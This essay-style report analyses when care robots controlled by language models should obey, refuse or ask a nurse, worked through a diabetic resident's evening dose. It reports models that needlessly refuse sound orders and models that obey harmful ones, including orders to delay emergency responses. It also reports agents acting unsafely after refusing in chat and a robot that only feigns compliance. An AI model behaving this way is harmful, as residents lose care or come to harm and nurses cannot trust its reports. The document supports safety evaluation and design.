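The results are good evidence that a language model should not control a care robot without other safeguards, but much weaker evidence about doubtful orders.

The setup, as Nakao and Takemoto describe it, doesn't tell the model who is giving the order. An instruction to increase the oxygen from a life support machine counts as harmful, though it could be urgent treatment if it came from a doctor. Some of the violations involving medical devices may therefore reflect missing information more than bad judgement.

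The test also gives models little opportunity to question an order. The simulated room includes a nurse, but none of the 11 skills calls or consults her. A model can ask a question in its text reply, but the best score is for a clear refusal with an ethical reason. The 11.9% refusal rate for harmless instructions excludes needless requests for confirmation, which would annoy a real nurse. The benchmark mainly measures whether a model obeys or refuses, but a robot given a doubtful order should often ask about it instead.

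The benchmark also doesn't cover more recent models. The newest it tested date from April 2026. Claude Sonnet 5, which Zhu and colleagues tested, came out later, as did Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) used to grade other models' replies in *Behavior Beyond Text*. Newer models generally did better in the benchmark, so its average probably overstates the risk from the best current ones.

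Later tests of software agents still give reasons for caution. Gupta and colleagues gave five open-weight models software tools for work in finance, healthcare, education and law. Across all four fields combined, the models took unsafe actions on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Explicit safety rules in the prompt reduced this rate for all five models, though only slightly for one. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of clinical agents, some leading models that were good at diagnosis broke safety constraints in more than half of high-risk cases.

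There is less evidence about robots themselves. The 2026 review *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* found that few studies systematically report how the robots fail or how caregivers should step in.

### Harmful orders obeyed and sound orders refused

A manufacturer can make either error rate look very low by ignoring the other. The table shows what would happen if a robot received 1,000 orders, ten of them harmful. That proportion is invented, and so is the stricter model, which obeys 10% of harmful orders and refuses 30% of sound ones.

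| Robot | Harmful orders obeyed, out of 10 | Sound orders refused, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 10 | 0 |
| Average model in Nakao and Takemoto's test | about 5 | about 118 |
| Stricter model | 1 | 297 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 990 |

The average model would refuse more than 120 orders, and fewer than five of those refusals would be justified. Staff would soon assume that any refusal was a mistake and would probably bring the item themselves without checking why the robot refused, so too many wrongful refusals can lead to the harm that justified ones should prevent. The real number of wrongful refusals could be higher, because Nakao and Takemoto's harmless instructions were plainly harmless, while a sound order for an unusual dose can look dangerous.

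Error counts don't show how serious each error is. A robot that wrongly refuses to bring a cardigan is a nuisance, but one that wrongly delays a dose of Parkinson's medicine can leave someone unable to move. The harm from obeying a bad order also ranges from trivial to fatal. A care home should therefore ask how often the robot wrongly refuses and how often it wrongly obeys, with separate figures for medicines, food and other errands. It should also ask how often the robot pauses to check with someone, since checking avoids both errors but takes up a nurse's time.

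### Acting without an order in an emergency

Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks a nurse robot for water. Another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, so the robot gives that patient priority over the errand. Abandoning the errand helps the second patient only if the robot also raises the alarm, which it should do even if nobody has told it to.

The case for letting a robot raise an alarm is that the robot doesn't have to know what is wrong. If Mrs Novak is sweating and confused, she might have low blood sugar, an infection or a stroke. Calling a nurse is right in all three cases, whereas sugar treats only one of them. If the robot is mistaken, the nurse has made an unnecessary trip. Actions such as turning on the light, opening the door for staff or staying with her are similarly safe. If she has fallen, lifting her off the floor is not safe, because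 she may have broken a hip.

Giving a drug requires a diagnosis, a dose and knowledge of what else the patient has taken, and it can't be undone. Glucagon, an injection for severe low blood sugar, releases sugar stored in the liver, so it may do little for a frail person who has hardly eaten for days. A robot should give a drug only under a clinician's order that covers the situation. Without one, it could still fetch the emergency kit for the nurse.

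False alarms take a nurse away from other residents, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. The care home should therefore agree on specific triggers, such as a fall, a resident who doesn't respond or a glucose reading below a set level.

The alarm should also run separately from the language model. Many of the models in Nakao and Takemoto's test followed orders to delay an emergency response, so a robot that relied on such a model to raise the alarm might stay silent if told to. The simulated system in *LLM-Orchestrated Framework* already treats fall detection and alerts as functions of the building, which would make this easier.

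### The gliclazide after the skipped dinner

Mrs Novak's doctor gave a sound order, and nothing suggests that the doctor lacked authority or meant her harm. But the order no longer fits her situation because she missed dinner, so the robot should hold off on giving her the tablet and ask the nurse.

If the robot delivered the tablet and reported the missed dinner, she could swallow the tablet before the nurse read the message. Refusing outright would be excessive, since the nurse may want to get her some supper and give her the tablet with it.

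The robot also has to be careful about what it tells Mrs Novak. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health agents that talk to patients, one agent told a patient to pause metformin, another diabetes medicine, without suggesting they check with a clinician. If the robot says, "You shouldn't take your diabetes tablet," she may refuse it tomorrow as well. It could instead say, "I'm checking with the nurse about this tablet," which tells her what is happening without giving medical advice.

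If she becomes drowsy, shaky or confused, or her glucose falls below 4 mmol/L, the robot should raise the alarm instead of waiting for an answer about the tablet.

Before the robot carries gliclazide, the care home could test it on two versions of this scenario that differ only in whether the resident has eaten. The robot should deliver the tablet if she has eaten and ask the nurse if she hasn't. Staff should run both versions because a robot that always asks or always delivers would pass one of them. They should repeat the test with different wording and incomplete meal records.

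## Calling a human and what to do while waiting

If the nurse answers within two minutes, asking her about the gliclazide causes very little disruption. If she is helping another resident in the bathroom, the question interrupts her and delays the tablet. If she never answers, the robot still has to decide what to do with the tablet. The care home therefore has to decide beforehand which doubts justify a call and what the robot should do when a call fails.

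### When a doubt is worth a call

Let *p* be the chance that an order is harmful, *H* the harm of obeying a harmful order, *D* the harm of withholding a sound one, and *C* the cost of a call, including the nurse's time and the delay. On average:

- obeying costs *pH*
- withholding costs (1 − *p*)*D*
- asking costs *C*, if the nurse always answers and is always right

The robot should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. As an illustration, let's say *H* = 100, *D* = 10 and *C* = 2. Obeying has a lower expected loss than asking when 100*p* is less than 2, so the robot should obey if *p* is below 0.02. Withholding has a lower expected loss than asking when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 2, so the robot should withhold without asking if *p* is above 0.80. Between those two values, it should ask.

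That range is wide because a call costs so little compared with either mistake. It narrows if the nurse is busy, absent or fallible.

| Situation | Average cost of asking | The robot asks when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse always answers and is always right | 2 | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| She is busy, so a call costs more | 5 | 0.05 and 0.50 |
| She misses half the calls | 2, plus half the cost of the robot's better remaining choice | 0.04 and 0.60 |
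| She always answers but is wrong 10% of the time | 3 + 9*p* | 0.03 and 0.37 |

In the last row, a wrong answer from the nurse either lets a harmful order go ahead or stops a sound one. This adds 0.1 × [100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)], or 1 + 9*p*, to the expected loss from calling. On these figures, asking would never be worthwhile if the nurse were wrong more than about 39% of the time.

When nobody answers, the robot can only obey or withhold. Let *p* be the probability that the instruction is wrong, *H* the harm of giving a wrong dose, and *D* the harm of missing a correct one. Obeying and withholding do the same expected harm when *p* = *D*/(*H* + *D*), which is about 0.09 if *H* is 100 and *D* is 10. If *p* is higher than that, the robot should withhold. The threshold depends on the task. For a Parkinson's medicine, missing a dose might do as much harm as taking a wrong one, which would put the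 threshold at 0.5. A single rule such as "if in doubt, hold the tablet" would then be wrong for some residents.

*p* is hard to estimate. A language model's own estimate is a poor guide, because such models obey many harmful orders and refuse many sound ones. The care home's records would be better. If nurses stop the tablet in 15 of every 100 calls about a missed meal, *p* for that kind of call is about 0.15. The robot could stop making a kind of call that changes the order less than 2% of the time, but establishing that would take roughly 150 calls without a change. Thirty calls without a change are still compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

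### When the robot's estimate is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from her orders. In the model, she knows what matters to her but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot sees the features of each possible action and uses her past orders to estimate how much weight she puts on each feature. It then picks the action that scores best under those weights, which may not be the one she has just ordered.

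They prove that if the robot's model is correct, the best version of this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person makes mistakes. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot obey too often, but it still did better than a fully obedient one. A robot that considers Mrs Novak's blood sugar and mealtimes but has no information about her swallowing has the more dangerous flaw, a missing feature.

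Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect such gaps. When a robot has estimated someone's preferences from only one order, acting on that estimate should nearly always mean following the order. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and records how often its estimate would have led to the same action. If the estimate would often have led to a different action, the robot's model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. A care home could similarly run the robot's checks silently for a few weeks and have nurses review the orders it would have questioned before allowing it to hold back any tablets.

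They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. This doesn't mean Mrs Novak's robot should deliver the gliclazide, because the robot in their model can't ask anyone, and the model assumes that the person and the robot see the same situation, whereas her doctor hasn't seen the uneaten dinner.

### What frequent calls do to nurses

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot receives 200 instructions a day and 1% of them are harmful. Its checks catch 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. The robot will call a human about 12 times a day, and about 10 of those calls will be unnecessary. It will also miss one harmful instruction every five days on average.

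By the earlier calculation, all 12 calls are worth making, because 15% is well above the 2% threshold. But the calculation treats each call separately, and ten needless calls today may affect how the nurse responds to the eleventh.

Hospitals know this problem well. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% of them require no treatment. The robot makes far fewer calls, but the share that are justified is no better. Alarm fatigue is the loss of sensitivity caused by frequent alarms, which leads staff to respond late or not at all. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

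But what nurses say about alarms may differ from what they do. Researchers who filmed 551 hours of care in a children's hospital counted 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports. The median response took 10.4 minutes. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how fast nurses responded, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses with fewer patients responded faster, taking 3.5 minutes if they had one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two. They responded to potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, so they were evidently sorting the alarms by importance.

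This weakens the simplest account of alarm fatigue, in which each false alarm slows the next response, but two hours is too short to rule out an effect that builds over a career. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced ones in 8.8. The experienced nurses may have become desensitised, or better at recognising which alarms could wait. The staffing result is more useful for a care home, because a robot can cause problems by calling someone who is looking after thirty residents as well as by calling too often.

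Drug alerts are a closer comparison than heart monitors, because they prompt a clinician to reconsider an order. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. One medical centre's system produced 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce a quarter as many alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

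A clinician with a high override rate isn't necessarily careless. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a perfect clinician would override 92% of them. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the danger that overriding becomes a habit and the clinician dismisses the real warnings too.

The same illustrative costs show how much that habit could matter. Without checks, the two harmful orders the robot receives each day cost 200. With checks and an attentive nurse, the total falls to about 43, with 23 from calling the nurse 12 times a day and 20 from harmful orders the checks miss. If the nurse approved 87% of the harmful orders the robot flagged, the total would return to 200, and the home would gain nothing from the checking system it bought.

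Calls can also endanger other residents by interrupting nurses. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity* (2010) describes a study of nurses giving medicines on six wards in Sydney. According to Medical Xpress' *Interruptions associated with medication errors by nurses* (2010), clinical errors increased by 12.7% with each interruption, and the estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Busy shifts may produce both interruptions and errors, so the interruptions may not have caused the whole increase. Still, *C* should include the risk to a resident whose medicine the nurse is preparing when the robot calls.

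Asking people not to interrupt a nurse may not be enough. *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* reports a trial in which nurses who wore the vests were interrupted in 15% of medication administrations, against 21% for nurses without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the vest group had already had fewer interruptions before the vests were introduced. A robot can at least be programmed to hold its minor questions until the medicine round is over.

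### Robots that learn when to ask

Better timing and selection can reduce the number of calls. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had found, so they couldn't watch it constantly. Each person did one session without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules (for example, when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds), and one with alerts from a learned policy. The policy had learned to predict how well the robot would manage alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

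| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People reported the highest workload when the robot never asked for help, probably because they had to keep checking on it. So a robot that never asks doesn't necessarily save staff any effort. If nurses can't rely on it to call them when someone misses dinner, a staff member has to monitor it.

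However, a care home couldn't copy the training method. The exploring robot could measure within seconds whether help had worked, by how much new ground it covered. Harm from a tablet is rare and may take hours to appear, and nobody should let a robot learn by trial and error which residents need to eat before taking one. But staff can make the second prediction themselves by asking who could help. The robot shouldn't ask a care worker about gliclazide if she can't make that decision, but it could usefully tell her that Mrs Novak hasn't eaten.

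Choosing a better moment to interrupt may improve how people see a robot more than it saves them time. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), a robot that estimated whether people were open to interruption interrupted them less often and seemed more considerate, but people didn't get more of their own work done.

Answering questions also takes effort from the patient. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (*To Ask or Not To Ask*, 2024) designed a feeding robot that can ask the person it is feeding how to pick up an unfamiliar food. They modelled how much work different questions caused, using data from 106 people, 14 of whom had limited mobility. People with limited mobility found the questions more work, so the robot adjusted what it asked. Mrs Novak might tire of a robot that asks how she feels every ten minutes.

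### What a call should contain

A robot should call one named person who has the authority to decide. If it calls everyone on the shift, each may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The message should state the reason for the doubt and a deadline for the decision. For Mrs Novak, it could read: "Gliclazide is due at 20:10, but she hasn't touched her dinner and I have no glucose reading. I am withholding the tablet for now. Please decide by 20:20 whether I should give it."

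Helping nurses sort their alarms can speed up their response. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses with a smartwatch designed for this reached alarms that needed action in a median of 3.3 minutes, compared with 8.1 without it, and spent about as much time with patients. A silent message also avoids disturbing residents. Nurses interviewed for *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* complained that the noise from falls alarms disturbed everyone on the ward, including people trying to sleep.

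Messages that nobody has to act on seem nearly useless. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in a hospital system with three levels of alert, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. More serious problems got stronger alerts, so the wording and force of the alerts can't explain the whole difference. Still, if a doubt is serious, the robot should hold the tablet until someone answers. Otherwise it can put the doubt in the end-of-shift summary.

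For deadlines, the most detailed design comes from a robot dog for older people who live alone. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, programmed it to ask "Are you okay?" when it detects a possible emergency, and to raise the alarm if the person doesn't confirm that they are safe. It waits 60, 40 or 20 seconds, depending on how strong the evidence is. New evidence can bring the deadline forward but never push it back:

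new deadline = min(current deadline, time now + waiting time for the current risk level)

Suppose the robot detects a fall and sets a deadline 60 seconds away. Ten seconds later it detects that the person is still lying down, which raises the risk to the highest level. That level allows 20 more seconds, so the new deadline is 30 seconds after the fall. If the camera then loses sight of the person, the deadline doesn't change. A command to stop halts the robot's movement but doesn't cancel the alarm. Meng and colleagues checked these rules in 105 automated trials and 25 that one researcher acted out. The trials show that the software follows the rules, but not that the waiting times suit older people.

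A care home could use the same principle over minutes instead of seconds. If Mrs Novak's glucose starts falling while the robot waits for the nurse, the robot should bring the deadline forward and keep it there even if she then seems brighter.

A robot should be more cautious about accepting the person's own reassurance. Yoon (2026), in *Ask Before It Tells*, describes a bedside robot that asks the person twice before it alerts anyone, which takes about 21 seconds. A wave cancels the alert. This makes false alarms less intrusive, but it can't help if the robot doesn't notice that something is wrong. The robot's better detection system prompted a question in 12 of 16 acted clips of distress. Another system, which had scored 97.7% on standard test videos, did so in only two. "I'm fine" might reasonably end a check after a stumble, but it shouldn't cancel an alarm about a glucose reading of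 3.2 mmol/L, because the person may be too confused to judge.

If the first person doesn't answer by the deadline, the robot should contact the next person in line, much as a nurse goes up the chain of command. The home should keep a separate list for each shift, because the day manager won't be on duty at nine in the evening.

### Safe defaults for different tasks

The table lists what the robot could do if nobody answers. The deadlines are invented, and a clinician would have to set the real ones for each resident.

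| Doubt | Who gets the call | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gliclazide is due and the resident has missed dinner | Nurse | 10 minutes | Keep the tablet, call the next person and watch for low blood sugar |
| A new prescription moves a Parkinson's medicine by half an hour | Nurse | Before the dose is due | Deliver it at the newly prescribed time and report |
| The resident asks for more sweets than agreed | Nurse | 15 minutes | Offer a snack the care plan allows and say that the nurse hasn't answered yet |
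| The resident stiffens while the robot is turning her | Nearest care worker | Immediate | Stop, support her in a safe position and sound the alarm |
| Glucose is below 4 mmol/L | Nurse and nearest care worker | Immediate | Follow the standing order if there is one and keep the alarm on |

The defaults differ because waiting can do more harm in one case than in the other. Withholding the gliclazide is safer, while delivering the Parkinson's medicine is probably safer because the doubt is slight and a missed dose is serious.

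A default should also have a time limit. Holding one dose of gliclazide overnight may be reasonable, but if the robot also holds the next two because nobody has resolved the first question, *D* is no longer small. Each time another dose is due, the robot should call someone more senior.

### Reporting against the patient's wish

When the robot calls the nurse, it also discloses something about the patient. Mrs Novak may not want anyone to know that she skipped dinner or refused a tablet, and she might ask the robot not to tell.

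Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems put a similar case to the public in Robohub's *Survey* (2016). They described Annie, an older woman living at home who refuses her medicine, and asked how far her robot may go against her privacy and autonomy. They later analysed answers from 223 people in the United States. Respondents learned that without the medicine Annie would develop one of eight conditions, ranging from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, they chose which of 12 responses the robot could make.

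Six of the responses concerned Annie's privacy. The robot could do nothing, make a private record for use in an emergency, text someone she trusted, text her doctor, or message one of two lists of people that she couldn't change. For the three most serious conditions (severe Parkinson's disease, severe depression and acute schizophrenia), people broadly accepted the private record and the texts to the doctor or trusted person, but disagreed about messaging the fixed lists. For milder conditions, they disagreed even about the smaller intrusions.

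People widely accepted repeating the request, but found restraining Annie to give her the medicine unacceptable in every condition. When Vanderelst and Willems asked people to rank the responses by how much each violated her privacy, agreement was only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for autonomy. People apparently agree more about what counts as coercion than about what counts as an intrusion.

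We can learn little from the survey about Mrs Novak's evening. The median respondent was 34, and the oldest was 67. In the story, the illness was certain, whereas missing one blood pressure tablet will probably have no effect. The story also didn't specify whether Annie was capable of making the decision, and respondents may have assumed that she wasn't when the illness was schizophrenia.

Older people may mind a robot reporting on them less than others expect. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, analysed what Draper and Sorell's focus groups said about monitoring. In one story, Marie, who has leg ulcers, isn't honest with her nurse about how little she walks. The groups of older people were the most willing to let the robot pass such information to professionals, and one participant saw no point in having the robot otherwise. But others in those groups called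 this kind of monitoring unethical or "Big Brother-ish", so a care home can't assume a new resident will agree to it.

How the nurse gets the information also matters. A paid carer in the UK suggested that Marie and her nurse could look at a printout together, which would be less invasive than the robot announcing that she had ignored it three times. Jenkins and Draper suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to their information and review those decisions from time to time. What seems fair also depends on the robot's role, because people expect a member of the health care team to report but may feel betrayed if a robot they treat as a companion does.

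Mrs Novak should decide what her daughter hears, as long as she is able to. A daughter who used to see what her mother ate may feel pushed aside if the robot sends that information only to the nurse. But if the robot reports to her automatically, she could learn more than she ever did from visiting. The robot shouldn't include her daughter in a call just because she is listed as a contact.

Caregivers don't want to hear everything either. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in some situations, but seven stressed that whether people keep using such a system depends on how much of it the caregiver will tolerate.

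For Mrs Novak, a workable agreement would let the robot tell the nurse anything that affects a medicine the nurse is responsible for, and keep most other things private. If she skips dinner on a night when she isn't due gliclazide and asks the robot not to tell the nurse, it could just record the meal as missed. Tonight it should tell the nurse even if Mrs Novak objects, because an earlier dose may still be lowering her blood sugar. It should also tell Mrs Novak that it is doing so, so that she can eat something or speak to the nurse herself.

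### The gliclazide when no nurse answers

By ten past eight, the robot has to report the missed dinner, the refused tablet, the request for sweets and the gliclazide that is now due. It should put all this in one urgent message, because the facts together suggest low blood sugar more strongly than any one of them alone, and because the nurse is then interrupted only once.

At the same time, the robot should ask a care worker to see Mrs Novak. The care worker can't decide about the gliclazide, but she can check whether Mrs Novak is sweating or muddled and offer her supper. If Mrs Novak eats, the nurse still has to decide whether to give the tablet late.

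No one has answered by twenty past eight, so the robot calls the on-call nurse manager and keeps the tablet in its locked tray. On the illustrative figures, withholding the tablet is the right default if her doctor thinks there is more than a 9% chance that taking it without food would harm her. Missing the dose may let her blood sugar rise overnight, but that is usually less urgent than a severe drop while she is asleep. The doctor should estimate the chance of harm when prescribing the gliclazide, so that the robot doesn't have to.

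Withholding the tablet doesn't remove the risk from the previous dose. If she has a glucose sensor, the robot can keep checking it. If she doesn't, somebody has to see her before she goes to sleep. If nobody has come by the time she starts getting ready for bed, the robot should sound the alarm, even if she seems well.

Suppose the nurse replies at ten o'clock, "OK, give it." She may be answering the message from ten past eight without realising that Mrs Novak still hasn't eaten and is now in bed. The robot should tell her this and ask again, because her answer can go out of date just as the doctor's order did.

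In the morning, the robot should report that Mrs Novak missed the dose, why she missed it, and which calls went unanswered. If calls like this go unanswered several times a month, the home should have a person, rather than the robot, bring gliclazide with dinner on shifts when no nurse is free to answer, because adjusting the robot's thresholds won't solve the problem.

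## Letting people overrule the robot, and who is then responsible

Suppose the robot tells the nurse in a second message that Mrs Novak is in bed and still hasn't eaten, and the nurse reads it and again replies, "Give it." Her reply is an override, a human's reversal of the robot's decision. She may have information the robot lacks, perhaps that a care worker took Mrs Novak some toast at half past nine, or she may be tired and wrong. The care home needs to decide in advance whether such a reply is enough to make the robot deliver the gliclazide, and who is responsible if the tablet harms Mrs Novak.

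### Stopping, cancelling and forcing

The word "override" covers three powers that different people should hold.

| Power | What happens | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the movement | The robot halts in a safe position and keeps its task. | Anyone nearby, including the patient and visitors |
| Cancel the task | The robot gives up the errand and reports that it has done so. | The patient, for anything done to her, and the caregiver in charge of that task |
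| Force the task | The robot does what it had declined to do. | Only a person with authority over that particular decision |

Everyone should be able to stop the robot, because a needless stop usually wastes only a minute, and the person under a lifting arm feels the pressure first. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), four older adults discussed robotic cabinets and carts, and wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. Lee and colleagues recommend making every action easy to pause, cancel or override, with buttons as a fallback if speech recognition fails. A frail resident may not be able to reach a button on the robot's back, so she needs a way to stop the robot from where she is lying.

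Cancelling a delivery of towels changes nothing important, but cancelling a medicine can amount to a treatment decision. If a care worker tries to cancel Mrs Novak's gliclazide, which would make her miss a dose, the robot should pass the request to the nurse.

Forcing the robot to deliver is often unnecessary, because the nurse can collect the tablet and take it to Mrs Novak herself. This takes longer than sending a message, but it lets her see Mrs Novak before giving her the drug. The robot's tray must therefore open for the nurse even when the robot has declined to deliver, because a locked tray would block the treatment itself.

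Hospitals already use a similar arrangement for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. Many pumps have a soft dose limit, which a nurse can override after a warning, and a hard limit, which she can't. A robot could treat an unusual dose as a soft limit and another resident's name on the packet as a hard one.

### Which refusals a person may overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues think it irresponsible to build machines that refuse commands unless people have the last word in at least some situations. They propose that the reason for a refusal should determine whether the user can overrule it. The cases in the last column are invented.

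| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? | Case in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No | The tray has jammed. |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | Mrs Novak wants sweets that will raise her blood sugar. |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No | A care worker wants the robot to rush hot soup through a crowded lounge. |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | The quickest way to bring the emergency kit could damage the robot's wheels. |
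| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A relative wants the robot to film a resident secretly. |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | A nurse needs the kit while the robot is collecting linen. |

To overrule a refusal based on safety or efficiency, the user must show that she has the authority to do so and accept liability for what follows. If the refusal is based on ethical, social or legal grounds, she must also answer the objection in a structured dialogue and understand which norm she is about to break.

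Slavkovik and colleagues use "user" to mean the person who gives the command. The user may accept a risk to herself, but not a risk to bystanders, who have no way to consent. In a care home, however, the person giving the command is often not the one at risk. The same is true in the paper's own example of a user who accepts a risk, where a surgeon wants to take an approach that a medical robot rates as too dangerous, though the patient is the one who could die.

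The gliclazide case raises the same problem, and neither reading of "user" gives a sensible rule. If the nurse is the user, Mrs Novak counts as part of the surroundings, and the nurse can never overrule the robot when it mistakenly refuses to bring a tablet. If the user is the person the robot serves, the nurse can accept a risk on Mrs Novak's behalf by tapping a screen.

The table also leaves out how serious the danger is. It allows users to overrule refusals that protect them, but Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog that won't lead its owner in front of a car running a red light, and they say the owner should have no power to insist. This is probably because the harm would be immediate and severe, which is a good reason to treat the case differently from one involving a few toffees.

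A better test for overruling a care robot would be whether the person who bears the risk, or someone with legal authority to decide for her, has accepted it. If Mrs Novak has capacity, she can then overrule a refusal to bring toffees that would only raise her blood sugar. The nurse can overrule a refusal to bring gliclazide if Mrs Novak is willing to take it. But if Mrs Novak has refused the tablet, nobody can make the robot press her to take it, because a nurse cannot replace Mrs Novak's consent by accepting liability.

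The "yes" for illegal commands also needs narrowing. Slavkovik and colleagues reason that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person may use one to break a norm and take responsibility for it later. That is plausible for their taxi passenger, who makes the taxi do an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. It is much less plausible for a manager who wants the robot to block a resident's door, because the resident would still be shut in her room even if the manager accepted the consequences afterwards.

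### Whether people use the power they have

The simplest safeguard is a person who can switch the robot off. Saadatzi, Logsdon and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptability of Using a Robotic Nursing Assistant in Health Care Environments*, tested a robot that people hold by a handlebar while it supports them and carries their drip stand. The 24 participants were nursing students, who took turns as nurse and patient in a simulated hospital. On each of 216 walks, the "nurse" stayed alongside with an emergency stop switch and had instructions to press it if the robot came too close to an object or anything dangerous happened.

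The students found the robot easy to use (5.42 out of 7) but only moderately useful (4.13), and gave 3.75 to the statement that it improved their job performance. Saadatzi and colleagues weren't surprised, because walking beside the robot takes a nurse as long as walking a patient with an ordinary frame. They suggest that a more independent robot would free the nurse for other work, but she would then be further away when the patient needed her to stop it. The study measured acceptance but not the students' reaction times, so it can't show whether the switch would prevent a fall.

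Another option is to give the patient more control. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 adults under 35 to imagine four versions of a household robot and rate from 1 to 5 how much control they would feel they had.

| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user drives it by remote control | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, and it then works alone | 2.5 |
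| It works alone on the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional elsewhere drives it | 1.4 |

These figures come from a statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to the ratings, and the last figure applies to a user with no particular trust in the professional. Handing control to a stranger reduced people's sense of control more than letting the robot act alone did. When the task was high-risk (fetching prescribed medicines after surgery), participants overwhelmingly ranked the robot they drove themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. Some doubted they could drive it well, which would be a bigger problem for Mrs Novak. But she could still set some of its rules, such as when it may enter her room. The participants were mostly young women with some college education, and none of them used the robots, so the order of the four versions is more informative than the exact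 scores.

People can also feel in control of a robot when they are not. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a one-armed robot with 18 people aged 74 to 90. It scratched their forearm, fed them apple sauce and wiped their arm with a dry cloth. They could tell it to move elsewhere, speed up or press harder. Each person tried each task with three versions of the robot. One adjusted its movement and replied aloud, one adjusted silently, and one paused as if listening, then carried on as before.

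Participants used the commands to speed up the feeding three- to fourfold, and the robot responded in 1.7 seconds on average. Spoken replies made it easier to tell what had changed. Everyone preferred the version with them, although one person thought the constant reassurance could become annoying.

In the scratching task, people easily spotted the robot that ignored them, because it never reached the sticker marking the target. In the wiping task, they often failed to notice it. Most rated it as successful, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the robot that obeyed. Some said they had felt the pressure change.

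A resident could therefore believe she had told a lifting robot to be gentler when nothing had changed. A spoken reply helps only if it is true, so the robot should measure the new force before announcing it. The study also shows why a stop shouldn't depend on a language model interpreting a complaint. When the silent version couldn't interpret what someone said, it paused and then resumed its previous movement. If a resident says, "This doesn't feel good," while a robot is moving her body, the robot should stop and stay still until it's clear what she means.

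The opposite problem is that people often follow a robot when they should overrule it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people to a room before artificial smoke and a fire alarm simulated an emergency. All 26 participants then followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only errors during the emergency itself made people stop following the robot in follow-up tests, and some still went towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The participants may have guessed that the fire wasn't real or felt obliged to finish the experiment.

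Politeness could also explain why more than half the participants in a University of Hertfordshire study followed a faulty robot's odd requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) summarises the study.

A study about medicine is closer to Mrs Novak's situation. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a home robot says it is four o'clock and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers that the medicine is due at five. When participants imagined themselves as the user, 113 chose four o'clock and 53 chose five. Sixteen of the 35 who thought the robot was probably at fault still chose the robot's time.

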